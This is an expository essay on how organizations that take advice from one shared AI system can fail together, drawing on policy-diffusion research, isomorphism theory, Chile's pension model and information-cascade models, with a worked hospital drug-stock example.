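# Correlated Failure When Many Organizations Take Advice from One AI

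## How one AI adviser could make many organizations fail together

Hospitals, firms and governments increasingly ask AI systems for advice on their practices, meaning any rules, policies or ways of working they can adopt. For example, they ask how much stock to hold or how to choose staff. When many organizations take recommendations from one AI system, or from several that give similar answers, they have a shared adviser. A shared adviser can spread a good practice quickly, but it can also spread a hidden weakness. Organizations with the same weakness may then suffer correlated failure, meaning that they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

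In a hypothetical case, 100 hospitals of equal size each stock a drug essential to intensive care. Twenty-five hold enough for 5 days, 25 for 15 days, 25 for 30 days and 25 for 60 days. Each hospital's pharmacy manager then asks the same AI system for the best practice and is told to hold 5 days' supply and reorder often, because stock ties up money and expires on the shelf. The advice is sound in ordinary months, and all 100 hospitals follow it. Then the only factory that makes the drug closes, and no deliveries arrive for 20 days.

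Every hospital runs out after 5 days and goes without the drug for 15. Under the old arrangement, 50 hospitals would have run out, a combined 500 daily supplies short. The other 50 would have finished the closure with 1,250 to spare, so lending could have covered the whole gap. The closure would have caused trouble even without any AI, so the shared adviser accounts for only the difference in harm between the two outcomes.

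The advice, though, made the hospitals' stocks smaller as well as uniform. The old stocks averaged 27.5 days' supply. If the AI had told every hospital to hold that much, none would have run out, a better result than the old, varied stocks gave. In a 40-day closure, the same advice would have left all 100 hospitals empty before the end, while under the old stocks the 25 hospitals with 60 days' supply could have kept going, provided they did not lend. When stocks are uniform, either every hospital runs out or none does, and whether that is worse than having varied stocks depends on how much the AI advises hospitals to hold and how long the closure lasts.

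### Four conditions

Shared advice produces correlated failure only if four conditions hold together:

1. Organizations receive similar advice.
2. Uptake is high, uptake being the share of recommendations that organizations put into practice.
3. The advised practice has a weakness.
4. An event exposes that weakness everywhere at once.

Later sections test these conditions separately, because evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For example, an experiment in which AI systems give every hospital the same answer doesn't show whether any pharmacy manager acts on it. How many managers follow the advice matters a good deal. If only 40 percent of the hospitals in each group had cut their stock to 5 days, 70 would have run out instead of 100, and some of the other 30 would have had plenty to lend.

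Similar practices, similar errors and simultaneous harm are distinct, and none implies the next. All 100 hospitals could be right to hold 5 days' supply if a second factory could take over within the week. The same supply could also be ample for a hospital beside the depot but dangerously little for one on an island, so the same practice would be an error only on the island. Even if 5 days' supply is too little for every hospital, they need not all run out at once. If the interruptions are local, such as a flooded road or a lost order, hospitals run out in different months and can borrow from their neighbors. Simultaneous harm also doesn't show that hospitals had similar practices, because a 20-day factory closure would exhaust a 15-day supply as well as a 5-day one.

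### What the organizations share

"The same AI" can describe three quite different arrangements, and they differ in how far a mistake travels and in who can correct it.

Organizations are most tightly linked when they all use the same deployed system. For example, 100 hospitals might all log in to a single service, with one underlying model, one set of instructions from the supplier and one database of delivery times. A wrong delivery time in that database reaches every hospital the same day, and so does the correction.

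In a looser arrangement, many products use one model. The hospitals buy stock-control software from ten vendors, each of which has added its own instructions and data to the same model. A vendor's mistake now affects only that vendor's customers, but a flaw in the model can reach all ten products. A manager who checks one product's answer against another's may also mistake two answers from the same model for agreement between two advisers.

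In the loosest arrangement, organizations use different models that still give similar answers. The developers may have trained them on much of the same text, or the published guidance may all recommend the same thing. If the models' advice were bad, no single company could withdraw it, and a hospital that switched suppliers to avoid doing what other hospitals do would get the same recommendation again.

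### How practices spread without AI

Organizations copied one another long before they had AI to consult. Political scientists distinguish policy diffusion from convergence. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, which opens a symposium on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, say that policy diffusion occurs when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect what a government decides. Convergence means only that practices become more alike over time, whatever the cause. Gilardi (2016) explains the difference in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* by saying that people who study diffusion care more about the process than about the outcome.

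A shared adviser fits this scheme awkwardly. If 100 hospitals consult one AI on the same morning and all cut their stock, they have converged, but no hospital's choice affected any other's, so on a strict reading no diffusion took place. Diffusion does take place if the AI's recommendation is based on records of what earlier hospitals did, since Simmons and colleagues allow for influence that passes from one government to another through international organizations or private bodies.

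Researchers commonly distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion. Learning is adopting a practice because evidence from others suggests that it works. Emulation is adopting a practice because respected or similar organizations have it, whatever its results. Competition is adopting a practice in order to win or keep resources, such as customers or investment, that rivals would otherwise take. Coercion is adopting a practice because a more powerful body imposes it or makes refusal costly. (Gilardi's own list has only the first three.)

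Learning and emulation are the hardest pair to tell apart from outside. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) call emulation "imitation" and explain that a learner focuses on the action while an imitator focuses on the actor. In their example, a child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it is learning, and a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. Gilardi adds a sign of emulation that an observer could look for in debates, which is that the burden of proof shifts from a practice's advocates to its opponents once the practice is widely accepted. In the hospital case, a manager who wanted to keep 60 days' supply would at some point have to justify a choice that used to need no justification.

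Trust in an AI's recommendations could grow through any of these mechanisms. A hospital might follow the AI because its past advice turned out well, because famous hospitals use it, because a rival has cut costs with it, or because an insurer requires it. Simmons and colleagues count a monopoly of information or expertise among the means of coercion, which is about as close as the older theory comes to describing a dominant adviser.

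Learning protects the hospitals less than one might expect, even though it alone depends on results. The 5-day rule succeeds in every month without a shortage, so a manager who studies other hospitals' records sees only success until the factory closes. Simmons and colleagues point out that Bayesian learning, in which people revise their beliefs as new data arrive, does not guarantee that they reach the truth, and that whole countries can draw the wrong lesson from one another. Shipan and Volden mention a shortcut that would make matters worse here. When success is hard to measure, policymakers may treat the fact that many others have adopted and kept a policy as evidence that it works.

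### Why organizations in a field grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that as a field of organizations takes shape, pressures from inside and outside push its members to resemble one another. They called this institutional isomorphism and named three pressures behind it. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need to meet society's expectations. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organization that does not know what to do copies one that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry the same standards into every organization that employs them. Any of these pressures can spread an organizational form that works no better than the one it replaces.

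DiMaggio and Powell's account already included a shared adviser, the consulting firm. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts a case they observed at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut the government money it relied on. WNET had many small, self-governing departments. The consultants recommended a more top-down structure, and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the folk hero who planted apple trees across the American frontier, because the firms spread "a few organizational models throughout the land."

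The WNET story is an illustration, but the station was also under pressure from its critics in Washington, so nobody can say how much of the change the consultants caused. It does show that people worried about organizations taking the same advice before AI existed.

### Algorithmic isomorphism

In each of DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures, people in an organization respond to something they see outside it, such as a government, a competitor or a profession. Endacott and Leonardi (2024), in *Artificial intelligence as a mechanism of algorithmic isomorphism*, propose that organizations can also become alike through the AI tool they use, without anyone looking at peers. Their earlier manuscript, *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, called this "endogenous isomorphism" because the pressure comes from software installed inside the organization.

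One customer's records are usually too thin for an AI system to learn from, so the vendor pools data from all its customers and the system looks for patterns that hold across them. The system then picks the action most likely to bring about an outcome the developers have chosen. Endacott and Leonardi call the first step aggregation and the second optimization. The resulting advice suits the average user. Every organization that lets the tool decide moves toward that average, so these organizations become more alike without copying one another. Managers may not notice, since they may well assume that the tool has learned from their own organization.

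Endacott and Leonardi illustrate this with a company they call Time Wizards, whose AI agent, "Liz" or "Leo", scheduled meetings for its users. They interviewed five developers and fifteen users, and spoke to thirteen of the users again six to nine months later. Users wanted an agent that learned their own habits, but the lead data scientist said that "Liz is trained in aggregate and the dialogue is optimized in aggregate." Salespeople made up a large part of the customer base, and users in other lines of work found that their calendars began to look like a salesperson's. A man at a startup, whose job had included long stretches of creative work alone, reported more outside meetings and more meetings with strangers. Another user said the agent booked the earliest slot both parties had free.

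The interviews make the idea plausible but give it only limited support. They record how people felt about their calendars after adopting one product. Endacott and Leonardi did not count meetings before and after, or compare users with people who did not use the agent. What the users noticed also has a simpler explanation. The developers built the agent to book as many meetings as possible, and a program with that goal would fill calendars even without any salespeople's data. Endacott and Leonardi recognize both sources of bias, the pooled data and the chosen goal, but their interviews do not separate the effects of the two. They also acknowledge a possible objection from sociologists, that the study may show only that a practice spread, not that it became an institution in DiMaggio and Powell's sense.

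Unlike the hospitals' adviser, Liz and Leo acted without waiting for approval. This bears on the four conditions because it made uptake close to automatic unless the user stepped in, as some did. One official learned to block out time for his own work before the agent could fill it. A pharmacy manager has to act on a recommendation before anything changes, and can decline it. The source of similarity may also differ. A general-purpose AI model might never learn from the hospitals that consult it. The pooled customer data central to Endacott and Leonardi's argument would then play no part, and any similarity would have to come from the model's original training or from the guidance it reads.

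Galang, Nylund and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic isomorphism*, use the same term for the process by which deep learning algorithms, rather than human agency, determine the form an organization takes. They expect wide access to AI to make organizations behave alike, and data to become the main source of competitive advantage. Their account goes well beyond calendars and drug stocks, and it does not fit easily with any case in which managers still choose whether to take the advice.

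In an earlier paper related to both proposals, *Isomorphism through algorithms*, Caplan and boyd (2018) examined how the algorithms of a single company, Facebook, can make a whole industry more alike, as organizations that depend on the platform change their practices to suit it. Those organizations know that they are adapting to something outside themselves, whereas algorithmic isomorphism does not require that awareness.

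Endacott and Leonardi see both a benefit and a drawback in pooling. It may spread the practices backed by the most data to every organization, but it may also remove the variety that organizations need to find better ones. In the hospital case, no hospital would still hold 60 days' supply, so none could show the benefit of doing so. Both effects remain conjecture. Algorithmic isomorphism is a theory, and neither the 2024 chapter nor the 2025 working paper measured whether organizations that use the same tool grow more alike. A direct test would record the practices of many organizations before and after some of them adopt a tool, and check whether practices converge faster among the adopters than among the rest.

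## Studies of how policies spread between governments

Political scientists have measured how governments copy one another's policies for decades. Their studies predate AI advice, but they give some idea of how much officials check whether a policy works before adopting it. This matters because a hidden weakness spreads more easily among people who don't check.

### Predicting who adopts next

Many of the American studies use event-history analysis, a statistical method for predicting when something will happen. Researchers build a table with one row for each government in each year. The outcome is 0 as long as the government lacks the policy and 1 in the year it adopts, after which that government drops out of the table. The researchers then estimate how the chance of adoption depends on what other governments had already done and on the government's own circumstances, such as its wealth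 and politics. A common form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (earlier adoption elsewhere) + c × (own circumstances)

where p is the probability that a government without the policy adopts it this year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. If b is above zero, governments are likelier to adopt after others have done so.

In Shipan and Volden's study of antismoking rules in US cities, for example, b was 3.98 when "earlier adoption elsewhere" was measured as the share of a state's population that other cities' rules already covered. A rise of ten percentage points in that share therefore multiplied the odds of adoption by e^0.398, or about 1.49. A city without a given rule had about a 1.5 percent chance of adopting it in an average year, so the rise would raise that chance to roughly 2.2 percent.

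A positive b doesn't prove that one government influenced another. Neighboring cities often have similar voters and problems, so they may adopt the same rule without watching each other, and researchers can control only for the similarities they can measure. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count copies as independent cases. The statistician Francis Galton raised this problem in 1889, when he commented on a paper comparing marriage laws across societies. As Gilardi recounts in *Transnational diffusion* (2012), Galton pointed out that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original."

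Telling learning from emulation is even harder, because adoption dates don't show why a government adopted a policy. One council may ban smoking in restaurants because a neighbor's ban worked, and another because it admires the neighbor. In the data, both adoptions appear as a 0 followed by a 1. Researchers therefore have to measure each mechanism indirectly, and they have used the same measures for both. Gilardi's 2016 article tabulates the measures that appear in a review of more than 100 diffusion studies. Researchers used geographic closeness to measure learning 10 times and emulation 11 times, and they used the number of earlier adopters 4 times for learning and 7 times for emulation. They used the policy's success more consistently, 18 times for learning and 3 times for emulation, but they often have no data on success.

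Another approach is to study how people discuss a policy. *Policy Diffusion* examined discussion of smoking restrictions in US states and found that the spread of the restrictions within a state's network predicted some of the terms people there used. Other governments' choices may therefore affect the debate about a policy as well as the vote on it.

### Antismoking rules in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden studied tobacco rules from 1975 to 2000 in the 675 US cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000. The rules limited smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. They measured learning by the share of the state's population that other cities' rules covered. They measured emulation, which they call imitation, by whether the nearest larger city in the same state already had the rule. For competition, they compared a city's population with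 that of nearby cities without the rule, since its restaurants might lose customers to them. They counted state laws as coercion, including laws that stopped cities from making their own rules.

Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four mechanisms. State laws that blocked local rules had the largest effect, cutting the odds of adoption by 94 percent. Imitation had a smaller effect. In a model that included all four mechanisms, a city's odds of adopting a rule were about 58 percent higher if its nearest larger neighbor had it. Before accounting for the other mechanisms, such a city was three times as likely to adopt the rule, but much of that difference was a response to adoption across the state.

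Shipan and Volden reran the model using what other cities had done two years earlier to see how long each effect lasted. The imitation coefficient fell by nearly half, from 0.456 to 0.243, and was barely distinguishable from zero. The learning coefficient fell by less than a quarter. They had predicted this pattern, reasoning that officials who want to look like a leading city copy it quickly or move on to something else, whereas evidence about a policy's effects stays useful for years.

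Larger cities imitated less and learned more. A larger neighbor's rule raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent in a city of 50,000 but by only 34 percent in a city of 500,000, and the estimated effect fell to zero at about 1.2 million people, a size few American cities reach. Each additional percent of the state's population under a rule raised the odds by 3.2 percent in the smaller city and 4.7 percent in the larger one. Shipan and Volden attribute these differences to big cities' more professional governments, which are better able to learn from other cities' experiments.

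The study's weak point is its measure of learning, which includes no data on whether the policies worked. Shipan and Volden argue that wide adoption was a reasonable sign of success because cities rarely repealed these rules and public health research found them effective. That assumption is fair for smoking rules but would be poor for a practice whose faults take years to appear, such as the hospitals' 5-day rule. In large cities, what they call learning might partly be a tendency to follow the whole state instead of one neighbor.

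### Copying success and copying allies

*States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) used a measure of success to study the changes US states made between 1998 and 2001 to the Children's Health Insurance Program, through which they insure needy children. Each row of the data was an ordered pair of states in a given year, one the possible copier and the other the possible model. Fifty states form 2,450 such pairs. Pairing states lets a researcher test whether the model's results affect the copier's choice, which is impossible when the data record only how many states have adopted a policy.

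States were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. In Gilardi's summary, success meant insuring more children while keeping costs low. This is better evidence of learning than the smoking study, though states learned selectively. Evidence of success mattered more for changes that lowered costs than for changes that raised them, and more when legislatures made the changes than when administrative agencies did. States also copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets. The study covers four years, which is long enough to see whether a program enrolls children but too short to reveal a weakness that only a rare event would expose.

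The children's program could be a favorable case. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers a much wider range, with 602 policies that states adopted from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states already had. Since then, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party had adopted it. Similarity between states' voters doesn't explain the change, because controlling for voters' policy views and for migration between states reduced the effect of geography by nearly half but hardly changed the effect of party control. In the same two decades, states that went from divided government to one-party control became more likely to adopt laws that the party favored.

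One example is the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, under the Affordable Care Act. The federal government paid the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 percent afterward. Republican states were still slower to join, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. In the 1960s, a state's politics had not predicted how soon it introduced Medicaid.

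DellaVigna and Kim describe patterns and do not claim to show causes. Their data lack the text of the laws, so they can't show whether one state copied another's wording. They also had no measure of effectiveness for most policies, and could sort only a smaller group, taken from economics papers, into effective and ineffective ones. Party politics had come to play a larger role in the spread of both kinds, which fits poorly with the hope that states mainly copy what works.

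### Chile's pension model

The closest historical parallel to a shared adviser comes from Latin America. Chile had replaced its state pension scheme, in which current workers pay for retirees' pensions, with individual accounts managed by private companies. From the late 1980s, nine countries in the region set up private pension systems inspired by Chile's, and three more passed laws but stalled in carrying them out. Weyland's *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform* uses field research in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru, including many interviews with the people involved, to examine how they made their decisions.

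Weyland argues that many Latin American officials working on pension reform relied on three mental shortcuts that psychologists had already documented. One is availability, the tendency to give too much weight to vivid information that is close at hand. Bolivia's budget director had looked for years for a way to stem the cost of pensions, and found it when José Piñera, the architect of Chile's reform, spoke at a business conference. El Salvador hired a Chilean consultant to advise on modest changes to its pension scheme and ended up with a plan to privatize it. The reform teams in Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru had little systematic contact with Argentina and Colombia, although both were designing reforms at the same time and, as democracies, had more in common politically with Bolivia than Chile's dictatorship had.

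Weyland argues that the representativeness heuristic led officials to draw firm conclusions from a small sample. Chile's pension funds returned an average of 13.81 percent a year from 1981 to 1994, and many reformers took this as proof that private pensions were better. From 1994 to 2003, the average was 6.37 percent. The headline returns also excluded the pension companies' high fees. Reformers also credited private pensions with Chile's rising savings and growth, but later statistical studies could not confirm this.

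Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point. "We took 90 percent [of the new system] directly from Chile," one reformer told Weyland. Most of the changes governments made were minor. Bolivia, for example, allowed only two pension companies for the first five years because its market was small.

The same circle of Chilean consultants advised several governments on pensions. Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru had the fewest pension specialists to check the advice. They relied on it most and copied Chile most closely, although their economies were less like Chile's and it was unclear whether private pensions suited them. Costa Rica, which had more expertise, commissioned a plan from Chile's chief pension regulator, rejected it, and turned to the main designer of Uruguay's mixed public and private system. Brazil kept its public scheme and reformed it, later adapting an idea from Europe.

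Five countries are too few to show that expertise made the difference. Weyland acknowledges that the countries that copied most also had weaker pension agencies and presidents who could more easily get a reform through. Two interviewees thought that their country would have privatized its pensions even without Chile's example. The cases still complicate the idea that learning is safe and emulation is risky, because the officials asked whether Chile's system worked, rather than simply following a fashion, and judged the evidence badly.

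### Why diffusion need not produce convergence

A policy can spread widely and still leave governments different from one another. If states copy only states controlled by the same party, a policy may reach every state under one party and none under the other. Influence can also make governments less alike, as in research cited in Gilardi's 2012 chapter, where successful democratic movements abroad led some autocrats to repress their own opponents. Gilardi's 2016 article reports overwhelming evidence against the prediction of simple theories that competing governments will undercut one another until taxes and standards are low everywhere.

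How similar governments' policies become also depends on what spreads. In work that Gilardi describes, Weyland distinguishes a policy principle, such as universal health coverage, from a policy model, such as Chile's pension system. A principle leaves room for many designs, while governments are more likely to adopt a model with few changes. If 100 hospitals accept the principle that they should keep stocks lean, some might hold 5 days' supply and others 20, so only some would run out during a 10-day interruption. If they all adopt a model that specifies 5 days' supply, all 100 would run out.

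Measures of convergence can mislead. Simmons and colleagues report that countries became more alike in the 1980s and 1990s in privatization, openness to foreign capital and democracy, though large differences between regions remained. They measured variation by dividing the standard deviation by the average, a ratio that can fall just because the average rises. Suppose the share of countries that are democracies grows from 30 to 60 percent, close to the change they report. If democracies are scored 1 and other countries 0, the ratio falls from 1.53 to 0.82, but the standard deviation rises slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, so two countries picked at random would be a little less likely than before to have the same kind of government.

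### A dispute about the four mechanisms

Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, argue that researchers measure the mechanisms of policy diffusion inconsistently because the mechanisms are poorly defined. Learning can mean one official revising beliefs after seeing new data, or a community of experts coming to agree on what is true. Competition usually means a race for investment, although the same pressures can lead governments to agree on a joint standard. Emulation is a leftover category for anything that depends on ideas of what is appropriate. The list is also lopsided, since it mostly assumes that governments calculate their advantage and deal with one another as equals.

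Blatter and colleagues would replace it with four types of diffusion named after motives. In interest-driven diffusion, governments weigh what a policy elsewhere means for interests at home. In rights-driven diffusion, they act within a binding legal order, such as the rules for joining the European Union. The other two depend more on ideas. Ideology drives one, and a desire for recognition drives the other, as when a government copies Western policies to look modern. Each type can operate within one policy field or across several, which makes eight pathways.

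Gilardi had taken nearly the opposite view in 2016, calling most new conceptual distinctions hairsplitting and blaming the confusion on measurement. Simmons and colleagues concede that the mechanisms sometimes mix but find it useful to separate them in theory. To learn why a council voted as it did, researchers need data on results, like Volden's, or interviews, like Weyland's, as well as better labels.

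Blatter and colleagues identify a gap in the treatment of experts. They say that Simmons and colleagues discuss expert communities as part of learning. But *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), a review of the field, places these communities under social construction, the theory closest to emulation. An AI that many governments treat as an expert could fit under either learning or social construction.

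### What a shared adviser might change

None of these researchers studied AI advice, so applying their findings to it is inference. The most hopeful possibility is that an AI could strengthen learning by pooling results from many governments. Suppose a practice fails badly in a random 1 percent of cities each year. Officials who watch only their own city for ten years have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it fail. An AI with the records of 675 cities would have, on average, nearly seven failures to draw on in the first year.

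That advantage disappears if the failures happen at the same time. Suppose instead that the practice is harmless until an event that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and then fails everywhere. The records of 675 cities now contain no more information about how often the event occurs than the records of one, and there is a 90 percent chance that ten years of pooled data show nothing wrong. Pooling therefore helps least with correlated failure. It also depends on governments doing different things. Volden, for example, could compare successful and failing programs only because states were running different ones.

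An AI might have helped Bolivia's officials, who had few specialists to consult. It could have told them about Uruguay and Europe, and warned them that a dozen years of high returns prove little. It might equally have recommended Chile's model because people had written so much about it. The officials could not have checked that advice any better than they could check their consultants' advice.

Officials could then mistake emulation for learning. An AI might recommend a practice mainly because many organizations have it, yet support the recommendation with reasons and figures, so an official who followed it would believe the evidence was good. This mistake is easy to make, and Shipan and Volden also treated wide adoption as a sign of success in their study. If the advice leads more organizations to adopt the practice and the AI treats those adoptions as further evidence, the result resembles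 an information cascade, in which each decision-maker copies earlier ones and ignores its own information.

Emulation might also last longer than it did among the cities. The effect of a larger neighbor weakened within about two years, but an AI could keep recommending a leading city's old choice to every new official who asked. The largest cities showed no sign of imitating others. If their staff consulted the same AI as everyone else, other cities would lose a source of independent judgment.

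Competition slowed the spread of smoking rules because councils hesitated to act before their neighbors did. An adviser that persuaded every council in an area at the same time would remove that reason to wait. When a practice saves money, as cutting drug stocks does, competition might lead rivals who got the same advice to adopt it faster.

An AI cannot compel organizations to follow its recommendations, but a government or an insurer could require them to do so or to justify refusing. The 94 percent drop in the odds of adoption where states blocked local smoking rules suggests that such a requirement could matter more than persuasion. Party politics might limit uniformity, at least in the United States. Democratic and Republican states might take an AI's advice only where it suited them, or consult different AIs, and end up in two blocs instead of one.

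Researchers would have trouble detecting much of a shared AI's influence in adoption records. If 50 cities adopt a policy on an AI's advice one year and 50 more do so on the same AI's advice the next, researchers using an event-history model could easily conclude that the second group learned from the first. This is a case of Galton's problem in which the AI is the common source. To avoid the mistake, researchers would need to know which governments asked which AI, and when.

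## Models of copying and of learning that stops too early

Adoption records rarely show why one organization copied another. In a mathematical model, researchers decide what each organization knows and how it chooses, then work out what follows. Such a model can show that organizations may all settle on the worse of two practices even when each makes the best use of what it knows, but it can't show how often real organizations behave as the model assumes.

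### Information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently modeled people who choose one after another. Each person has private evidence, called a signal, which may be wrong. Each also sees what earlier people chose, but not their signals. An information cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any signal a person could have, so the person makes the same choice whatever their signal is.

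In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, and restaurant A starts with a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people then get signals in favor of B, but the one person whose signal favors A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's signal, sees that it cancels their own, and chooses A because the initial odds slightly favor it. Since the second person would have chosen A with either signal, the third learns nothing from that choice, is in the same position as the second, and also goes to A. All 100 people end up there, although their combined evidence overwhelmingly favors B. Banerjee calls the damage a "herd externality", because when the second person ignores their own signal, everyone after them is unable to learn from it.

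### A worked example

Suppose hospitals decide one at a time whether to hold a 5-day or a 30-day supply of a drug. One rule is better for all of them, and at the start both rules are equally likely to be the better one. Each hospital studies its own delivery records, and its study points to the better rule 70 percent of the time, independently of the other studies. Each hospital sees the earlier hospitals' choices but not their studies. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own study, as in Banerjee's model.

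The first hospital does what its study recommends. The second also follows its own study, even if that study disagrees with the first hospital's choice, because the evidence is then balanced. Both choices therefore show what the studies recommended. If the two choices differ, they cancel out and the third hospital is in the same position as the first. A cascade starts as soon as one rule leads by two choices. If both hospitals chose 5 days, for example, the third has two studies in favor of 5 days and at most one, its own, against, so it chooses 5 days whatever its study shows. That choice adds no evidence, so every later hospital does the same.

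The odds are easiest to calculate by taking the hospitals in pairs. Both studies in a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Each pair therefore has a 0.58 chance of starting a cascade, which takes 1/0.58, or about 1.7, pairs on average. That is about 3.4 hospitals. The probability that the cascade is wrong is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.155

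or about 15.5 percent.

A hospital that joins the cascade acts sensibly, since the crowd is right 84.5 percent of the time and the hospital's own study only 70 percent. But the group leaves most of its evidence unused. If 100 hospitals shared their studies and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The cascade is only about as accurate as a vote among five hospitals, and when it is wrong, nearly all the hospitals are wrong together.

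The way hospitals settle ties affects how often wrong cascades form. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin, and their formula gives a wrong cascade about 25 percent of the time. A hospital that matches the first one by coin toss looks as if its own study agreed, so a single study can start a cascade. Banerjee points out that everyone might agree in advance to keep the first few people from seeing one another's choices. If the first nine hospitals chose this way, the majority of them would be right just over 90 percent of the time, and every later hospital would benefit.

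The worked example leaves out some features of real decisions. A stock level is a number, and a hospital that picks 22 days instead of 5 or 30 reveals something about how strong its evidence was. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), explains that cascades typically disappear when people can adjust their choices finely, and do less damage when there are many options. When signals are right 70 percent of the time, the typical error in the eventual choice, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5 with three options and below 0.2 with five. An adviser that recommended one exact figure might undo this benefit, because hospitals would then choose only whether to follow the advice.

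Cascades also end if some people occasionally get evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd's choices, although that can take a very long time. The survey cites some evidence that people copy this way. Patients have refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them, and financial professionals in a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes instead of their own signals.

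### Why cascades are fragile

A little public evidence can break a cascade even after 1,000 hospitals have joined it, because the cascade still rests on the two-study lead that started it, and every later hospital can work this out. Suppose the lead favors 5 days' supply, and a public report as reliable as one hospital's study recommends 30 days. The report cuts the lead to one study. A hospital whose own study favors 30 days now finds the evidence balanced and follows its own study, so choices reveal information again. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, an even weaker report is enough, because the second person may have chosen by tossing a coin.

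A few such reports can make a correct cascade much more likely. When private signals are right 75 percent of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the 1,000th person has an 81 percent chance of being in a correct cascade. An average of one public report per 1,000 people raises that chance to 86 percent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 percent.

They suggest a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None of them grew it in 1945, 60 percent did in 1947, and only 3 percent did two years later, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. The growers could discover that fault by eating the corn. For hospitals that hold 5 days' supply, the cascade may not break until there is a shortage, and they might then all try to build up their stocks in the same week.

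Conformity is fragile in this way only when it comes from information. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast it with conformity that comes from penalties for being different or from the advantages of doing what others do. Those kinds grow stronger as more people join. If an insurer required hospitals to follow an AI's recommendation, one contrary report would change very little.

### One AI signal for everyone

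A shared adviser might give every organization the same signal. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a signal to the 1992 model to study AI labels that mark news stories as true or false. The same mathematics applies to hospitals. Suppose an AI recommends one of the two stock rules and is right 75 percent of the time, which makes it more accurate than any single hospital's study. The first hospital follows the AI even if its own study disagrees. Because its choice reveals nothing about that study, the second hospital is in the same position and also follows the AI, as do all the others.

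The hospitals are now right 75 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for their cascade without the AI. Having a good adviser has made the group less accurate, even though every hospital made the best choice it could with the information available.

Lu and colleagues compare a group that follows the AI from the start with one that treats the AI as weaker evidence than a person's own signal. When private signals are right 70 percent of the time, following the AI is better only if it is right more than about 84.5 percent of the time, which is exactly how often the hospitals' own cascade is right. The threshold rises with the harm done by shared mistakes. By their formula, it is about 96 percent if an AI error that everyone copies does five times as much harm as the loss of a correct AI answer.

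A weak AI can also do harm, even when everyone knows how weak it is. If it is right 65 percent of the time, hospitals still follow their own studies at first, but the AI's recommendation works like an early vote, so one hospital agreeing with it is enough to start a cascade. Lu and colleagues' formulas give a final accuracy of about 79 percent in this case, again worse than having no AI.

People don't follow the model exactly. Lu and colleagues tested it on data from an earlier experiment in which groups of 11 people judged news stories one after another. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, and people's unaided impressions were right only about 51.5 percent of the time, so perfectly rational participants would all have followed the AI. The average participant gave it about half as much weight as their own impression, although a minority relied on it enough to follow it immediately. Even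 this partial reliance had a large effect. When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its answer reached the truth well under half the time. Judging news stories is very different from setting hospital policy, but the experiment suggests that people may only partly follow an AI's advice even when it is much more accurate than they are.

### Pooling evidence or counting adoptions

An adviser could prevent the cascade if it collected every hospital's study before making a recommendation. It would give every hospital the same advice, but with 100 independent studies that advice would almost always be right.

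This depends on the studies being independent, which they wouldn't be if all the hospitals used delivery records from the same calm decade. It also depends on hospitals continuing to do the studies. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a version of the model in which getting a signal takes a little money or effort. The first person gets one. The second person copies the first, because another signal of the same strength could at best produce a tie and so isn't worth getting. Everyone else does the same, and the group relies on a single signal. Hospitals that expected an AI's advice to be better informed than their own judgment would have a similar reason to stop studying their own deliveries, and the AI would eventually have no new evidence to pool.

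An adviser that counts adoptions as evidence makes a cascade worse. If it knows only that 50 hospitals hold 5 days' supply, and treats each as an independent judgment, it mistakes a lead of two studies for a lead of 50. A contrary report that would have made a careful hospital reconsider then has almost no effect on the advice. The survey describes models by Eyster and Rabin and by Bohren in which people make this mistake because they overlook how much their predecessors copied. They can become almost certain of the wrong answer, and the cascade gets harder to break as it grows. Lu and colleagues find that an outside observer who makes the same mistake becomes more overconfident with every person who agrees.

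A real AI model may do some of both. Guidelines and announcements are easier to find in published text than hospitals' internal studies, so a model trained on that text probably has more information about what organizations do than about the evidence behind it.

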